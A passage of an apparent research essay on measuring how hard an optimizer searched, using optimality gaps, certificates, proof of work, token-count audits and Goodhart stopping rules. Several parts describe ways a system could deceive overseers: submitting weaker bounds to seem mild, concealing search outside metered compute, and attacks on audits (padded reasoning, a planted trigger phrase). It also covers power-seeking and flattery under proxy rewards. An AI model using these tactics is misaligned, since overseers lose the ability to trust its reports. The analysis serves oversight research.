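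They tried measuring values from the worst outcome. This version replaces the probability of doing at least as well with the share of the default's expected value, measured above the worst case, that comes from outcomes at least as good. They rejected it because a terrible outcome with zero probability would affect every score, and they write that it could make a score arbitrarily low. Under their formula, though, such an outcome brings the score back to Yudkowsky's count. A and C scores 2.4 bits when the worst outcome is an empty knapsack, and 3.3 bits when the outcomes include an impossible one worth minus a million. The sensitivity is still a good reason to reject the formula.

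Another proposal, by the researcher John Wentworth, translates utility into the length of a description, but doubling the utility scale doubles the number of bits. The same problem affects any measure that averages over outcomes, is zero whenever the expected utility equals the default's, and rises whenever the expected utility rises. Such a measure can only be the utility itself with a particular zero and unit.

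Some replies argue that optimization means moving up a ranking, so the order of outcomes is enough. Others suggest giving up bits and measuring improvement over the default average, which is 10.9 for the ten knapsack sets. A and D is then 0.86 standard deviations above average. It also covers 56% of the distance from the average to the maximum:

(16 − 10.9) / (20 − 10.9) = 0.56.

Adding 1,000 to the value of every packing changes neither figure. Calculating the second figure requires the maximum, but using a proven ceiling instead gives a lower limit on the true share. With the ceiling of 21 from the first relaxation, that lower limit is 50%.

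### Where the measures disagree

On a single problem with a fixed default, closeness to the optimum and selection strength never rank two outputs in opposite orders, because both depend only on the output's value. They can disagree across problems. In an example from the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, solutions are worth between 0 and 1, and half are worth at least 0.99. One bit of selection then gets within 1% of the optimum, and another 100 bits would add almost nothing to the value.

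The table compares one draw from that problem with five knapsack results. The default picks each of the ten feasible sets with equal probability. KL divergence describes the process rather than the single output, so a lucky draw from the default has zero divergence. A program that always packs nothing diverges from the default as much as an exact search does, because KL divergence ignores the objective.

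| Output and its source | Candidates examined | Shortfall from optimum | Selection strength | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C, from the greedy heuristic | 1 | 0% | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| A and C, from checking all 16 combinations | 16 | 0% | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| A and C, from one lucky random draw | 1 | 0% | 3.3 bits | 0 bits |
| A and D, from an unlucky best-of-16 | 16 | 20% | 1.7 bits | 2.5 bits |
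| Empty knapsack, from a program that never packs anything | 0 | 100% | 0 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Solution worth 0.99, from one draw on the easy problem | 1 | At most 1% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

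## What a gap shows about how extreme an output is

Solvers already report on closeness to the optimum, so an overseer might be tempted to treat a leftover gap as a sign of restraint. The argument goes like this:

1. The system stopped with a reported gap of 5%.
2. Its output is therefore 5% short of the best possible value.
3. The system therefore optimized mildly.

When a solver stops early with a 5% gap, its output may fall short of the optimum by anything from zero to 5%. Even an output that is 5% short may be one that an ordinary process would almost never produce, so the gap doesn't show that the output is ordinary. Nobody seems to have argued otherwise in print, but the mistake is easy to make.

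### The shortfall may be zero

According to Gurobi's *MIP logging*, the optimal value can lie anywhere between the incumbent's value and the dual bound. An output with a nonzero gap may therefore already be optimal, as it was when the solver stopped early on the knapsack with A and C. This is common in practice. In *MIPGAP not closed*, a reply on Gurobi's support forum, Miltenberger tells a customer that the last phase of solving usually produces no new solutions.

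A tolerance doesn't stop the solver from reaching the optimum either. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* explains that the gap often falls in jumps, so a run can end with a much better solution than the tolerance requires. On the knapsack, if the solver doesn't round its bounds, the gap goes from 5% to 4.2% and then to zero, so a user who sets a 4% tolerance gets a proven optimum.

What the overseer wants is the true shortfall, which researchers express as a percentage called the primal gap. *Machine Learning Augmented Branch and Bound for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* defines it, when the optimum and the solution's value don't have opposite signs, as

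primal gap = |optimum − solution's value| / the larger of their absolute values.

This is 0% for A and C, and 15% for B and C, which are worth 17. The formula requires the optimum, so researchers use it to compare solvers on problems that have already been solved, but it can't be used during a run on a new problem.

An AI system that benefits from looking mild could also inflate its gap. A certificate proves that an upper bound holds, but not that it is the lowest one the system knows. A system that has proved 20 to be the knapsack's optimum could submit multipliers that prove an upper bound of 21, for a gap of 5%, or 21.67, for a gap of 8.3%. Both certificates would pass any checker, so an overseer who rewards large gaps gives the system a reason to submit weaker bounds than it can prove.

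### How to prove that an output falls short

The argument's first step can be repaired with a different kind of evidence. To prove that an output x is at least some amount below the optimum, it is enough to show a better feasible solution y. *Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks* (2020) makes the underlying point for minimization: any feasible solution gives a guaranteed bound on the optimum. In a maximization problem with objective f and dual bound U, this gives

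f(y) − f(x) ≤ true shortfall of x ≤ U − f(x).

Suppose a system packs A and D, worth 16. The packing A and C, worth 20, proves that the shortfall is at least 4, and the ceiling of 21 proves that it is at most 5. The output is therefore between 20% and 24% below the optimum. Anyone can check the lower limit without multipliers or search trees, by adding up the weights and values of A and C.

This kind of proof also avoids the problem that some ceilings may have no short proof. Whenever an output falls short, a better solution exists, and that solution is itself a short proof of the shortfall.

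To find that solution, somebody has to search more successfully than the system did, and if the system is the best optimizer available, perhaps nobody can. If an attempt fails, the overseer can't tell whether the output is optimal or the searcher is weak. The overseer could ask the system itself for the better solution, but then the system has to do the harder search that the overseer hoped to avoid. For example, a solver could search the knapsack problem exhaustively, return B and C, and attach A and C as valid proof that the output is 15% short.

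The better solution may also be harmful. Dantzig's vinegar menu would have proved that his wife's diet was far from the maximum of his proxy, and writing down the menu harms nobody. But if the objective is how strongly a message persuades its reader, the proof that a message is not extremal is a more persuasive message, which the overseer has to keep away from people. If the better solution were harmless and just as good in other respects, the overseer would use it in place of the output.

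A program could check the better solution, report its value and delete it. A zero-knowledge proof is stricter, because it convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the certificate that proves it. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson proved in the 1980s that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, every statement with a short certificate has such a proof. An overseer could therefore learn that a better solution exists without seeing it, but the system would still have the solution.

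### A small shortfall can take a great deal of selection

A proof that an output is 5% below the maximum doesn't show that the output is mild, because the gap measures value rather than rarity. For example, suppose the outputs are strings of 100 bits, the objective is the number of ones, and the default is a fair coin toss for each bit. The table gives the shortfall from the maximum of 100 and the selection strength.

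| Ones in the string | Shortfall | Selection strength |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 0.9 bits |
| 60 | 40% | 5.1 bits |
| 70 | 30% | 14.6 bits |
| 80 | 20% | 30.7 bits |
| 88 | 12% | 49.9 bits |
| 95 | 5% | 73.8 bits |
| 100 | 0% | 100 bits |

A 100-bit string with 88 ones is only 12% short of the maximum, but 100 fair coin tosses produce at least 88 heads only about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. They produce at least 95 heads, a shortfall of 5% or less, about once in 10²² attempts.

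In MAX-3SAT, by contrast, getting similarly close to the optimum takes very little selection. If some assignment satisfies every clause, a random assignment is only 12.5% short of the optimum on average. In a large formula whose clauses share few variables, about half of all assignments do at least that well, so reaching this level takes about one bit of selection.

The difference matters for hidden harm. A process that picks at random among the strings with at least 88 ones makes each of them about 10¹⁵ times as likely as the default does. If the harmful strings are among them, the expected harm rises by the same factor. A random assignment in MAX-3SAT is a draw from the default, so it does not raise the expected harm. An overseer who knows only that both outputs are about 12% short of the optimum can't tell these situations apart.

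A shortfall is also weak evidence of what kind of solution the output is. Energy planners have studied this in detail. Their models usually return the cheapest system that meets demand, and a method called Modeling to Generate Alternatives explores the designs that cost slightly more. *G-ORACLE* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The planner finds the lowest cost, constrains the cost to stay within a set margin of it, and repeatedly looks for the design that is most extreme in some other respect, such as the capacity of one technology.

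For systems that import fuels made with electricity, *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) uses a 10% cost margin to look for designs that cost slightly more than the cheapest but have a different structure. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (2025) cites research in which designs vary widely without large differences in cost. Planners welcome this variety because it lets them consider goals that the model leaves out, such as fairness between regions.

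The same variety is a risk for an overseer. A system that stays 10% short of the best value could use that slack to push an unmeasured quantity to its limit. The procedure for generating alternatives is designed to do this, once for each direction.

The energy literature also suggests comparing a plan's gap with the gaps of real systems, which is more useful than relying on a round number like 5%. The stakeholder study mentions an analysis that found the UK's past energy system deviated from the cost optimum by 9% to 24%. By that standard, a plan within 5% of the minimum cost would be unusually close to the optimum for real planning.

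### Why a threshold permits extreme outputs

If the overseer told the system what is good enough instead of measuring the shortfall, that threshold would set a minimum and no maximum, as the example of the pink car showed. An agent that accepts any option that meets a threshold is called a satisficer, and the option it accepts can still be the optimum. Suppose a solver may stop as soon as it has a packing worth at least 13. The greedy heuristic's first complete packing is A and C, which is the optimum, so the solver stops there.

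Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that satisficers may be as dangerous as maximizers. His example is an agent whose utility, the number it assigns to an outcome, is the number of paperclips it makes. Its target is an expected utility of 9, which it reaches once it is 90% sure of having made ten. The argument has three steps:

1. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Expected utility is therefore at least as high with a maximizer in charge.
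2. If the satisficer has any strategy that reaches the target, turning itself into a maximizer reaches the target too.
3. If the strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is easy, becoming a maximizer is the easier way to reach the target.

Readers correctly objected that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change. The argument shows that a satisficer may become a maximizer, not that it wants to, so the title overstates the case. But one reader found a case where a satisficer has to become a maximizer to meet its target. A contestant on a game show has a target of 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or moves on to a second round, where she can take 9 or decline them and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10, which raises her expected total to 9.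 She could also reach 9 without rewriting herself if she committed before the toss to declining the 9 paperclips, but this is the same plan a maximizer would follow.

Another reader proposed capping the utility, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add nothing to it. This removes one oddity of the original agent, which would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips because the expected number is 10. But an agent that maximizes a capped utility still gains from making success slightly more certain, so it has the same reason to keep using resources as the painter of the pink car.

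### Choosing at random among acceptable outputs

The best defense of thresholds is to add a rule for choosing among the outputs that pass. A threshold alone doesn't determine which one the agent chooses, so the result depends on the search method. If the agent instead picks at random from the passing outputs, extreme outputs are unlikely wherever moderate ones far outnumber them.

Suppose the agent picks uniformly at random from all 100-bit strings with at least 60 ones. Its pick has about 61 ones on average, and the chance that it has 88 or more is about one in 30 trillion. This agent is a quantilizer whose fraction q is the share of default outputs that pass the threshold, here 2.8%. By the quantilizer guarantee, its expected hidden harm is at most 35 times the default's.

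Random choice is practical if the threshold is modest. Coin tosses produce a string with at least 60 ones in about 35 attempts, but one with at least 88 would take about 10¹⁵ attempts. The energy models allow a shortcut because they are convex, which means any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Planners can therefore generate many alternatives within seconds. Whole-number problems don't allow this, since half of one packing plus half of another is not a packing.

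*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that moderate outputs outnumber dangerous ones. In its simplest example, Pac-Man can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings, and a maximizer stays alive in four of them. The paper's theorem generalizes this count. If, for every setting of an agent's goal that leads to a smaller set of outcomes, there are n rearranged settings that lead to a larger set, then among the rearrangements of any goal, those that favor the larger set outnumber those that favor the smaller one by at least n to 1. An agent that stays alive or gains power can reach more outcomes, so most goals favor doing so.

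The same count applies to an agent that chooses at random above a threshold. If it picks with equal probability among the endings worth at least 5, it survives for certain in two of the six assignments and half the time in the other four. That is an average of two-thirds, the same as the maximizer. Random choice makes the agent's score less extreme, but the agent is still just as inclined to keep its options open.

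How much this matters is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the earlier theorem on which this one builds does not support predictions of catastrophe. Power can be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it by any means necessary. Money would help Thorstad with many aims, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Predicting catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which goes far beyond surviving in Pac-Man.

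The count also assumes that the random agent in the example treats all endings alike apart from their utility. An overseer can change this by having the agent draw from a default in which people rarely seize power. Plans that seize power then stay rare among the acceptable ones, unless the threshold selects for them. The safety of random choice, like that of any quantilizer, is therefore limited by the safety of its default.

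Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, replace the threshold with a target range, which can have a maximum as well as a minimum. Their agent has to bring the expected total of one or more quantities into this range. With a single quantity, it works as follows:

1. Find two reference policies whose expected totals are far enough apart that the target range overlaps the interval between them.
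2. In each state, choose among the available actions with probabilities that keep the expected total within the range.
3. After each action, work out a new target range for the state that results, and repeat.

Many choices of actions usually meet the target, and Dima and colleagues choose among them using separate safety criteria. If one reference policy's expected total lies above the whole range, that also proves that the agent's policy falls short of the maximum, just as finding a better packing proves that a knapsack solution is not optimal.

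The method needs a complete model of a finite environment in which no state ever recurs, and these conditions are hard to meet outside simple tasks. Its guarantee also covers only averages. An agent told to average 61 ones could produce 100 ones half the time and 22 the other half, so the additional safety criteria have to rule out such extremes.

### What a gap is good for

A small gap proves that an output is close to the maximum, although a large one can't show that it is mild. An overseer could therefore set an alarm for gaps of, say, 5% or less. For the knapsack with a ceiling of 21, the alarm would flag A and C, which have a gap of exactly 5%, but not A and D, which have a gap of 31%.

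If the ceiling is valid, the alarm goes off only when an output is close to the maximum, but the absence of an alarm is little evidence that the output is far from it. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem, even a perfect solution has a gap of about 31% with the best ceiling anyone knows how to compute efficiently, so the alarm would never go off. It would go off constantly in routine planning, where people want solutions close to the maximum, and on easy problems, where ordinary outputs already get that close. The alarm is most useful where the objective is a doubtful proxy and near-maximal outputs are rare under the default.

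The overseer should compute the ceiling independently, since a system could avoid the alarm by submitting a weak one. The overseer can do this without looking for better outputs. *Optimization Bounds from the Branching Dual* (2019) describes a search tree built only to prove a bound, whereas an ordinary solver also looks for good solutions. The tree starts from a known bound, which may be weak, and strengthens it by branching for as long as the user is willing to compute. Because this method only lowers the ceiling, it could suit an overseer who wants to measure how extreme an output is without creating another extreme one, though nobody seems to have used it for this purpose.

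A gap also limits how much further search could improve the output. If the incumbent has value v and the ceiling is U, the improvement is at most U − v. Suppose a delivery plan saves $1,000,000 and a solver has proved that no plan saves more than $1,010,000. Stopping now gives up at most $10,000 in savings, and possibly nothing. There is a clear case for stopping if another day of computing costs more than $10,000, or if the overseer thinks the risk of further optimization outweighs the possible gain.

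This limit holds only for the problem as stated. Giving the system more trucks or wider access to a company's accounts makes new plans feasible, so the old limit no longer applies. The overseer therefore needs a new limit before deciding whether a request for either is worth granting.

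## What a certificate shows about how hard a system searched

A gap bounds how much further search could improve an output, but an overseer can learn little from it about how much search has already happened. Past search matters because a flawed proxy becomes more misleading as the agent compares more options. The overseer sees only the action the agent chose, which could be the same whether the agent compared five options or 500.

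### One answer, many histories

In 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number published as a challenge, into two primes of 125 digits each. The computation took about 2,700 years of processor-core time. Anyone can check the result in a fraction of a second by multiplying the two primes.

An AI system that produces these primes today may have repeated the long computation, found a much faster algorithm, copied the primes from a web page, or memorized them in training. It could also have guessed them, though the odds are negligible. The people who made the challenge didn't need to search at all, since they started with the primes and multiplied them. The multiplication check gives the same result in every case, so the overseer can't use it to determine which one occurred.

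Selection strength, which measures how rare an output this good would be under the default, can't distinguish these cases either. The commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* who imagined equally easy buttons for the best possible world and for a taco calls the measure "behaviorist" because it depends only on the state reached, not the route to it. Picking up a bottle of water from the table is trivial, while making one out of scattered atoms would be extraordinarily hard, but both end with a bottle in hand. The objection is sound if someone uses the measure to gauge effort, which Yudkowsky treated separately.

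Solvers do record their work, usually as a count of nodes processed. This count is misleading too, because much of the work goes into lowering the ceiling and doesn't change the solution. On the four-item knapsack, a solver that starts with A and C processes one, three or five nodes, depending on how it proves the ceiling, and returns the same packing each time.

The work done up to the last change of incumbent would be a better measure, because nothing after that point affected the output. It is still imperfect, because lowering ceilings also guides the search by pruning. The overseer also has to trust the program that wrote the log. A certificate can't replace the log, because it needs to contain only the proof. Cheung's group, for example, trimmed the record of the search from their certificate file.

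### Proof of work

There is a way to certify a minimum amount of computation. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed in 1992 that senders of email should have to solve a small computational puzzle for each message, which would make junk mail expensive. Adam Back's version from 1997, which Bitcoin later adapted, uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. It can serve as a certificate of effort in three steps:

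1. The overseer sends a fresh random string as a challenge.
2. The prover tries one number after another until the hash of the challenge and the number together begins with d zeros.
3. The overseer computes that one hash and counts the zeros.

Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ᵈ, so the prover needs 2ᵈ attempts on average. For d = 40 that is about 1.1 trillion attempts, or 18 minutes on a machine that computes a billion hashes per second. For d = 60 the same machine would need about 37 years. Checking takes one hash in either case.

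A prover may still find a single solution by luck. A prover who makes only 1% of the average number of attempts succeeds about 1% of the time. The overseer can reduce this uncertainty by setting many smaller puzzles. Solving 1,024 puzzles with d = 30 also takes 1.1 trillion attempts on average, but a prover who makes only 90% of that number has less than one chance in a thousand of solving them all.

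The guarantee depends on an unproven assumption that nobody knows a faster method than trial and error. Without that assumption, a rare result may have taken little effort to produce. A random hash begins with 100 zero bits about once in 10³⁰ attempts, and 100 coin tosses come up all heads equally rarely. No existing computer can find such a hash, but a one-line program can print 100 heads.

Most tasks that people give to AI systems have no such link between the result and the minimum effort needed to produce it. Proving that a delivery plan took some minimum effort would require showing that no quick method finds it, and theorists have few such proofs. A minimum based on the best known algorithm stops holding when somebody finds a better one, and OpenAI's new algorithm for linear programming appeared after decades of work by others. The overseer can't fix this by attaching a hash puzzle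 to the task, because a system could compute a trillion hashes and then pack the knapsack with the greedy heuristic.

### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist and computer scientist, proposed in the 1980s a way to define the work contained in an output itself. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x. The logical depth of x at significance level s is

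D_s(x) = the shortest running time of any program that prints x and has at most K(x) + s bits.

Without the limit on program length, every string would seem shallow, because a program can contain the whole string and print it quickly. With the limit, a million ones are shallow, since a short loop prints them quickly. A sequence of a million coin tosses is almost certainly shallow too. No program much shorter than the sequence can reproduce it, so a program that contains the whole sequence is within the limit, and that program is fast. A deep string has a short program that takes a long time to run. A table of the best move in every chess position is probably deep, because a short program could compute it from the rules by exhaustive search, but the search would take an immense time.

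Bennett showed that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one. An overseer who knew that an output was deep could infer that somebody had done a long computation, but not that the system had done it, since copying a deep string is quick.

In practice the overseer can't know, because no program can compute logical depth for every string. The proof is by contradiction:

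1. Suppose some program computes D_s(x) for every x.
2. For any x, we could then run all programs up to slightly more than the length of x, each for D_s(x) steps, and find the shortest one that prints x. Its length, L(x), is between K(x) and K(x) + s.
3. We could therefore write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one for which L(x) is greater than M + s, where M is a number far larger than the length of this new program. That is possible because writing down a large number takes few digits.
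4. The printed string has K(x) > M. But the new program prints it and is much shorter than M, which is a contradiction.

### Why a ceiling needs a meter

Hash puzzles certify a minimum number of attempts, but an overseer who fears too much optimization wants a maximum, which no output can certify. Suppose an output could pass a test only if the system had made at most 1,000 attempts. The system could find a passing output within 1,000 attempts, save it, make a million more attempts, and then submit the saved output. It could do the same with any log or certificate attached to the output.

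Rerunning a search doesn't show how much work the system did in total. If a solver stopped at a work limit, an overseer can repeat the run exactly and confirm that it gives the same answer. This proves that that much work is enough to produce the output, but the system may have spent a week finding the settings that let a short run succeed.

An upper limit on how much a system searched has to come from evidence about the machines. If an overseer sends a new problem to a computer that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and the answer arrives after 60 seconds, the computer used at most 6 × 10¹⁶ operations on it. This figure doesn't include work done before the problem was sent, or work that the system delegated to other machines, programs or people. The overseer therefore has to meter everything the system can use, or cut off its access to whatever isn't metered. This is simplest when the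 overseer runs the search, for example by drawing the samples for best-of-N.

### Effort settings and token budgets

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many models reason at length before they answer, and the number of reasoning tokens is the most common measure of their effort. Anthropic's documentation describes two controls on this number for its Claude models. The effort setting is soft guidance, and the model adjusts the length of its reasoning to the complexity of the request. The maximum number of tokens is a hard cap.

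Only the cap sets an upper limit, and it applies to each response separately. A user can therefore send the same request 1,000 times and keep the best answer without exceeding the cap.

Users also have to trust the provider's token count. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Token Inflation* that commercial services often charge for the full reasoning but return only a summary, partly to keep competitors from training similar models on the reasoning. Researchers have therefore designed audits of hidden token counts, and Hoque's team attacked three of these audits.

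### Audits of hidden token counts

*CoIn* (2025) has a trusted third party check the provider's count of hidden reasoning tokens. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of 256 tokens and commits to them in a hash tree, which prevents later changes. The auditor samples blocks and checks whether their meaning fits the rest of the reasoning and the answer. In the original experiments, this method detected inflated counts with a success rate of up to 94.7%.

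But a copied block fits just as well as the original. Hoque and colleagues inflated the count by 1,469% on average, without detection, by adding copies of the entire reasoning. Rejecting exact duplicates does little, because adding a few tokens makes each copy different. A stricter check caught 95% of the reused blocks that differed by one token, with false alarms in 7.4% of cases, but only 56% of those that differed by ten.

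The second audit, PALACE, comes from *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). It predicts the length of the reasoning from the question and the answer, and flags reports far from the prediction. But the provider writes the answer, so it can influence the prediction. Adding the word "boxed" to the end of the answer raised the prediction by 82 tokens on average, and rewriting answers in a longer style raised it by 30%. The provider also supplies the auditor's training data. When Hoque's team planted a trigger phrase in about 5% of the training examples with short reasoning, answers containing the phrase raised the prediction by 247%.

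The third audit applies when users can read the reasoning but can't be sure how the provider split it into tokens, since the same text can be split in several ways. A statistical test compares each reported count with an estimate and adds up the evidence over many responses. Its designers limit false alarms to 5%. Hoque's team added 10,000 tokens to the reported count for every tenth response and subtracted 41 from each of the others. Over 1,000 responses this inflated the total by 51%, and the test never raised an alarm.

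All three audits target over-reporting, because customers pay by the token. An overseer looking for concealed search has the opposite worry, and the designs offer little help with it:

- CoIn's hash tree fixes the blocks that the provider submits, but it can't show that the provider submitted all of them.
- PALACE might flag a count that is far too low for the answer. But a system that reasoned ten times as long as usual, and reported the usual length, would match the prediction.
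- In the statistical test, under-reporting lowers the evidence of cheating, and the attack used it for this purpose. A two-sided test could help, but it would need careful calibration to avoid false alarms.

The first two points are inferences from the designs, since Hoque's experiments cover only providers who want to overcharge.

Even an accurate token count isn't an exact measure of search. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes reporting tokens that don't exist from padding the reasoning with irrelevant text. A padded response contains every token billed, but many of them contributed nothing to the answer.

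Hoque and colleagues conclude that the token count has to come from something the provider doesn't control. One option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that counts tokens and signs a receipt. When the reasoning is hidden, a provider could still feed the enclave invented text, so the receipt would also have to be tied to the model's actual computation. They discuss such enclaves but don't build one, and the cost at scale and the need to trust hardware makers remain open problems. A receipt also can't give an overseer a maximum for the system's total computation, because it covers only the tokens that passed through one enclave.

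### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On October 6, 2026, the day it released the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 groups of mathematical problems. The papers show that the model worked on at least those problems, but not how many others it failed to solve. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), but the papers could have been exactly the same if the true number had been 40,000.

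*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result used on average as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, or about 1,100 hours for all 372 results. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, including them raises the total to about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours for each problem with a result.

Leech and colleagues also note that 42% of the results come with a complete certificate for the proof checker Lean. One of them is a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI said that its standard procedure didn't produce this result, and Leech's group infers that the proof took far more than three hours to find. The Lean certificate can't confirm this, because Lean checks only whether each step follows from the others, not how long the system took to find them.

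The number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether a theorem with a certified proof is true, but it does affect how capable the model seems, since one success in ten attempts is less impressive than one in two. The number matters more when a fallible judge picks the winner, because the best-looking of many attempts may be the one whose errors are hardest to spot. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers a challenge with ten research problems, reports that humans chose some of its proofs as the best of a few attempts.

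Unless a company discloses how many problems it tried, outsiders can only guess. OpenAI described an earlier set of results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, as "a selection". In a Mastodon post, theHigherGeometer (2026) later passed on an unconfirmed rumor that the company had tried about 500 problems to get the ten.

A group of mathematicians asked AI companies for this information a week before the October release. After a survey with more than 600 replies, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommended that companies publish the prompts, time taken and estimated cost for each result, along with the number of problems of comparable difficulty that their models had tried and failed to solve. OpenAI gave the total number of problems and the average computation, but released prompts for only ten results.

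The blog post *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof* reports that First Proof, which organized the February challenge, has stricter rules for its public track. Entrants must submit a complete transcript of their exchange with the AI and a record of the cost or the number of tokens. An entrant who made twenty attempts could still submit the transcript of one and leave out the rest.

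## When to stop if the objective is only a proxy

An overseer can't determine how much search is too much from a record of the search alone, even a complete one. If people care about the objective itself, they can keep searching until further gains are too small to justify the computing time. But if the objective is a proxy, the true objective may peak and then fall while the proxy is still rising. The search should end near that peak, which the overseer usually can't observe.

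Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, but the reward is often only a proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves a stopping rule for this case. The rule requires a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can differ, measured as an angle.

### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Their explanation is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is found by multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action and adding the results, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program,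 like Dantzig's diet problem.

Suppose an assistant can flatter the user, answer plainly or not reply. Users rate these responses 10, 8 and 0, and the ratings are the proxy. The true usefulness of the responses is 7, 9 and 0. A policy consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so the polytope is a triangle. Training starts with equal probabilities and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

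1. The assistant replies more often, both with flattery and with plain answers. The proxy and the true usefulness rise together.
2. The path reaches the edge of the triangle, where the assistant always replies. It can't go straight on, because no probability can fall below zero.
3. The path turns along the edge, and flattery replaces plain answers. The proxy rises more slowly than before, and the true usefulness falls.

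| Point on the path | Flattery | Plain answer | No reply | Proxy | True usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Turn | 5/9 | 4/9 | 0 | 9.11 | 7.89 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 7.00 |

In larger problems, the feasible region has many faces, and the optimization path can turn each time it reaches one. Karwowski et al. prove that the proxy reward never rises faster after a turn than before it. As training continues, the path turns further from the proxy's direction, so true reward becomes more likely to fall.

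### The stopping rule

The proxy and the true reward each have a direction in which they rise fastest. Suppose the overseer knows that the angle between these directions is at most θ. The rule is to stop at the first policy for which the next step has

(gain in proxy reward) / (change in behavior) < sin(θ) × (size of the proxy reward).

The change in behavior is the straight-line distance between the two policies' points. The size of the proxy reward is its slope in the steepest direction, ignoring the limits set by the faces. (The loop condition in the paper's pseudocode appears to have this inequality reversed, but the corollary that states the rule has it this way around.)

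The rule works because a step is certain not to lower the true reward only if its direction is within 90° − θ of the proxy's. The step's slope divided by the steepest slope is the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy, and cos(90° − θ) = sin(θ).

For θ = 30°, sin(θ) is 0.5, so training stops when the proxy's slope falls below half its steepest value. In the example, the slope is 7.48 before the turn and 1.41 after it, which is 19% of the steepest value. The rule stops training at the turn, where the true usefulness is 7.89, before the usefulness can fall to 7. The real angle is 23°, so 30° is a valid upper limit.

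The rule can give up some true reward, because the overseer doesn't know which of the possible rewards is the true one. If flattery were worth 9 and plain answers 7, the angle would be only about 1°, which is also within the limit. Stopping at the turn would then give a usefulness of 8.11 when 9 was possible. But as long as the proxy's slope never increases along the path, no other stopping point on it has a higher worst-case true reward.

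### What the rule cost in experiments

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated environments, such as grids with a cliff and randomly generated worlds. They created proxies at different angles to the true reward by mixing it with a second random reward in varying proportions. The true reward first rose and then fell as optimization increased in 19.3% of 30,400 data points, but in none when they used the stopping rule.

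The average loss of true reward from stopping early ranged from about 10% in the random worlds to 44% in the cliff worlds. Losses varied widely in the random worlds, where the median was only about 0.1%. They tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. True reward fell in only about a fifth of cases, so an overseer who cares about average performance might prefer to let training run. The stopping rule suits cases where a fall in true reward would be much worse than a missed gain.

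An overseer who can consult experts doesn't have to give up the remaining reward. Karwowski's group also describes a version in which the overseer asks for more information at each stop. In the example, the overseer would ask an expert whether plain answers are better than flattery, correct the proxy, and continue with a smaller θ. If the corrections become accurate enough, this process ends at the true optimum.

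### Slope and gap

A gap test with a 5% tolerance would not have stopped the solver at the turn, where the proxy is 9.11, its maximum is 10, and the reported gap is therefore 9.8%. The solver would have continued until the assistant flattered users 76% of the time, when the true usefulness would be 7.48. The gap shows how much proxy value remains but not how much behavior must change to obtain it.

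The slope test needs no ceiling, so it avoids the difficulty of proving one. Its inequality also holds for any two policies, however far apart, so an overseer can use it to judge a single large change. The same geometry applies to the four-item knapsack, where a packing's value is the sum of its items' values:

- Going from an empty knapsack to A and C gains 20 over a distance of √2. That is 78% of the steepest slope, so the change is safe if the listed values are within 51° of the true ones.
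- Going from B and C to A and C gains 3 over the same distance, or 12% of the steepest slope. This change is safe only if the listed values are within 6.7° of the true ones.

A modest error in the values of A and B could make the second change a mistake, even though it reduces the solver's gap from 24% to 5%. Nobody seems to have built this test into a solver.

### How many samples to draw

With best-of-N, the amount of optimization depends on a single number. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are exploits, which are worthless but have the highest proxy scores. The true quality of every other output equals its position in the proxy ranking, from 0 to 0.95. Best-of-N returns an exploit whenever it draws one, so the average true quality is

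N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N + 1).

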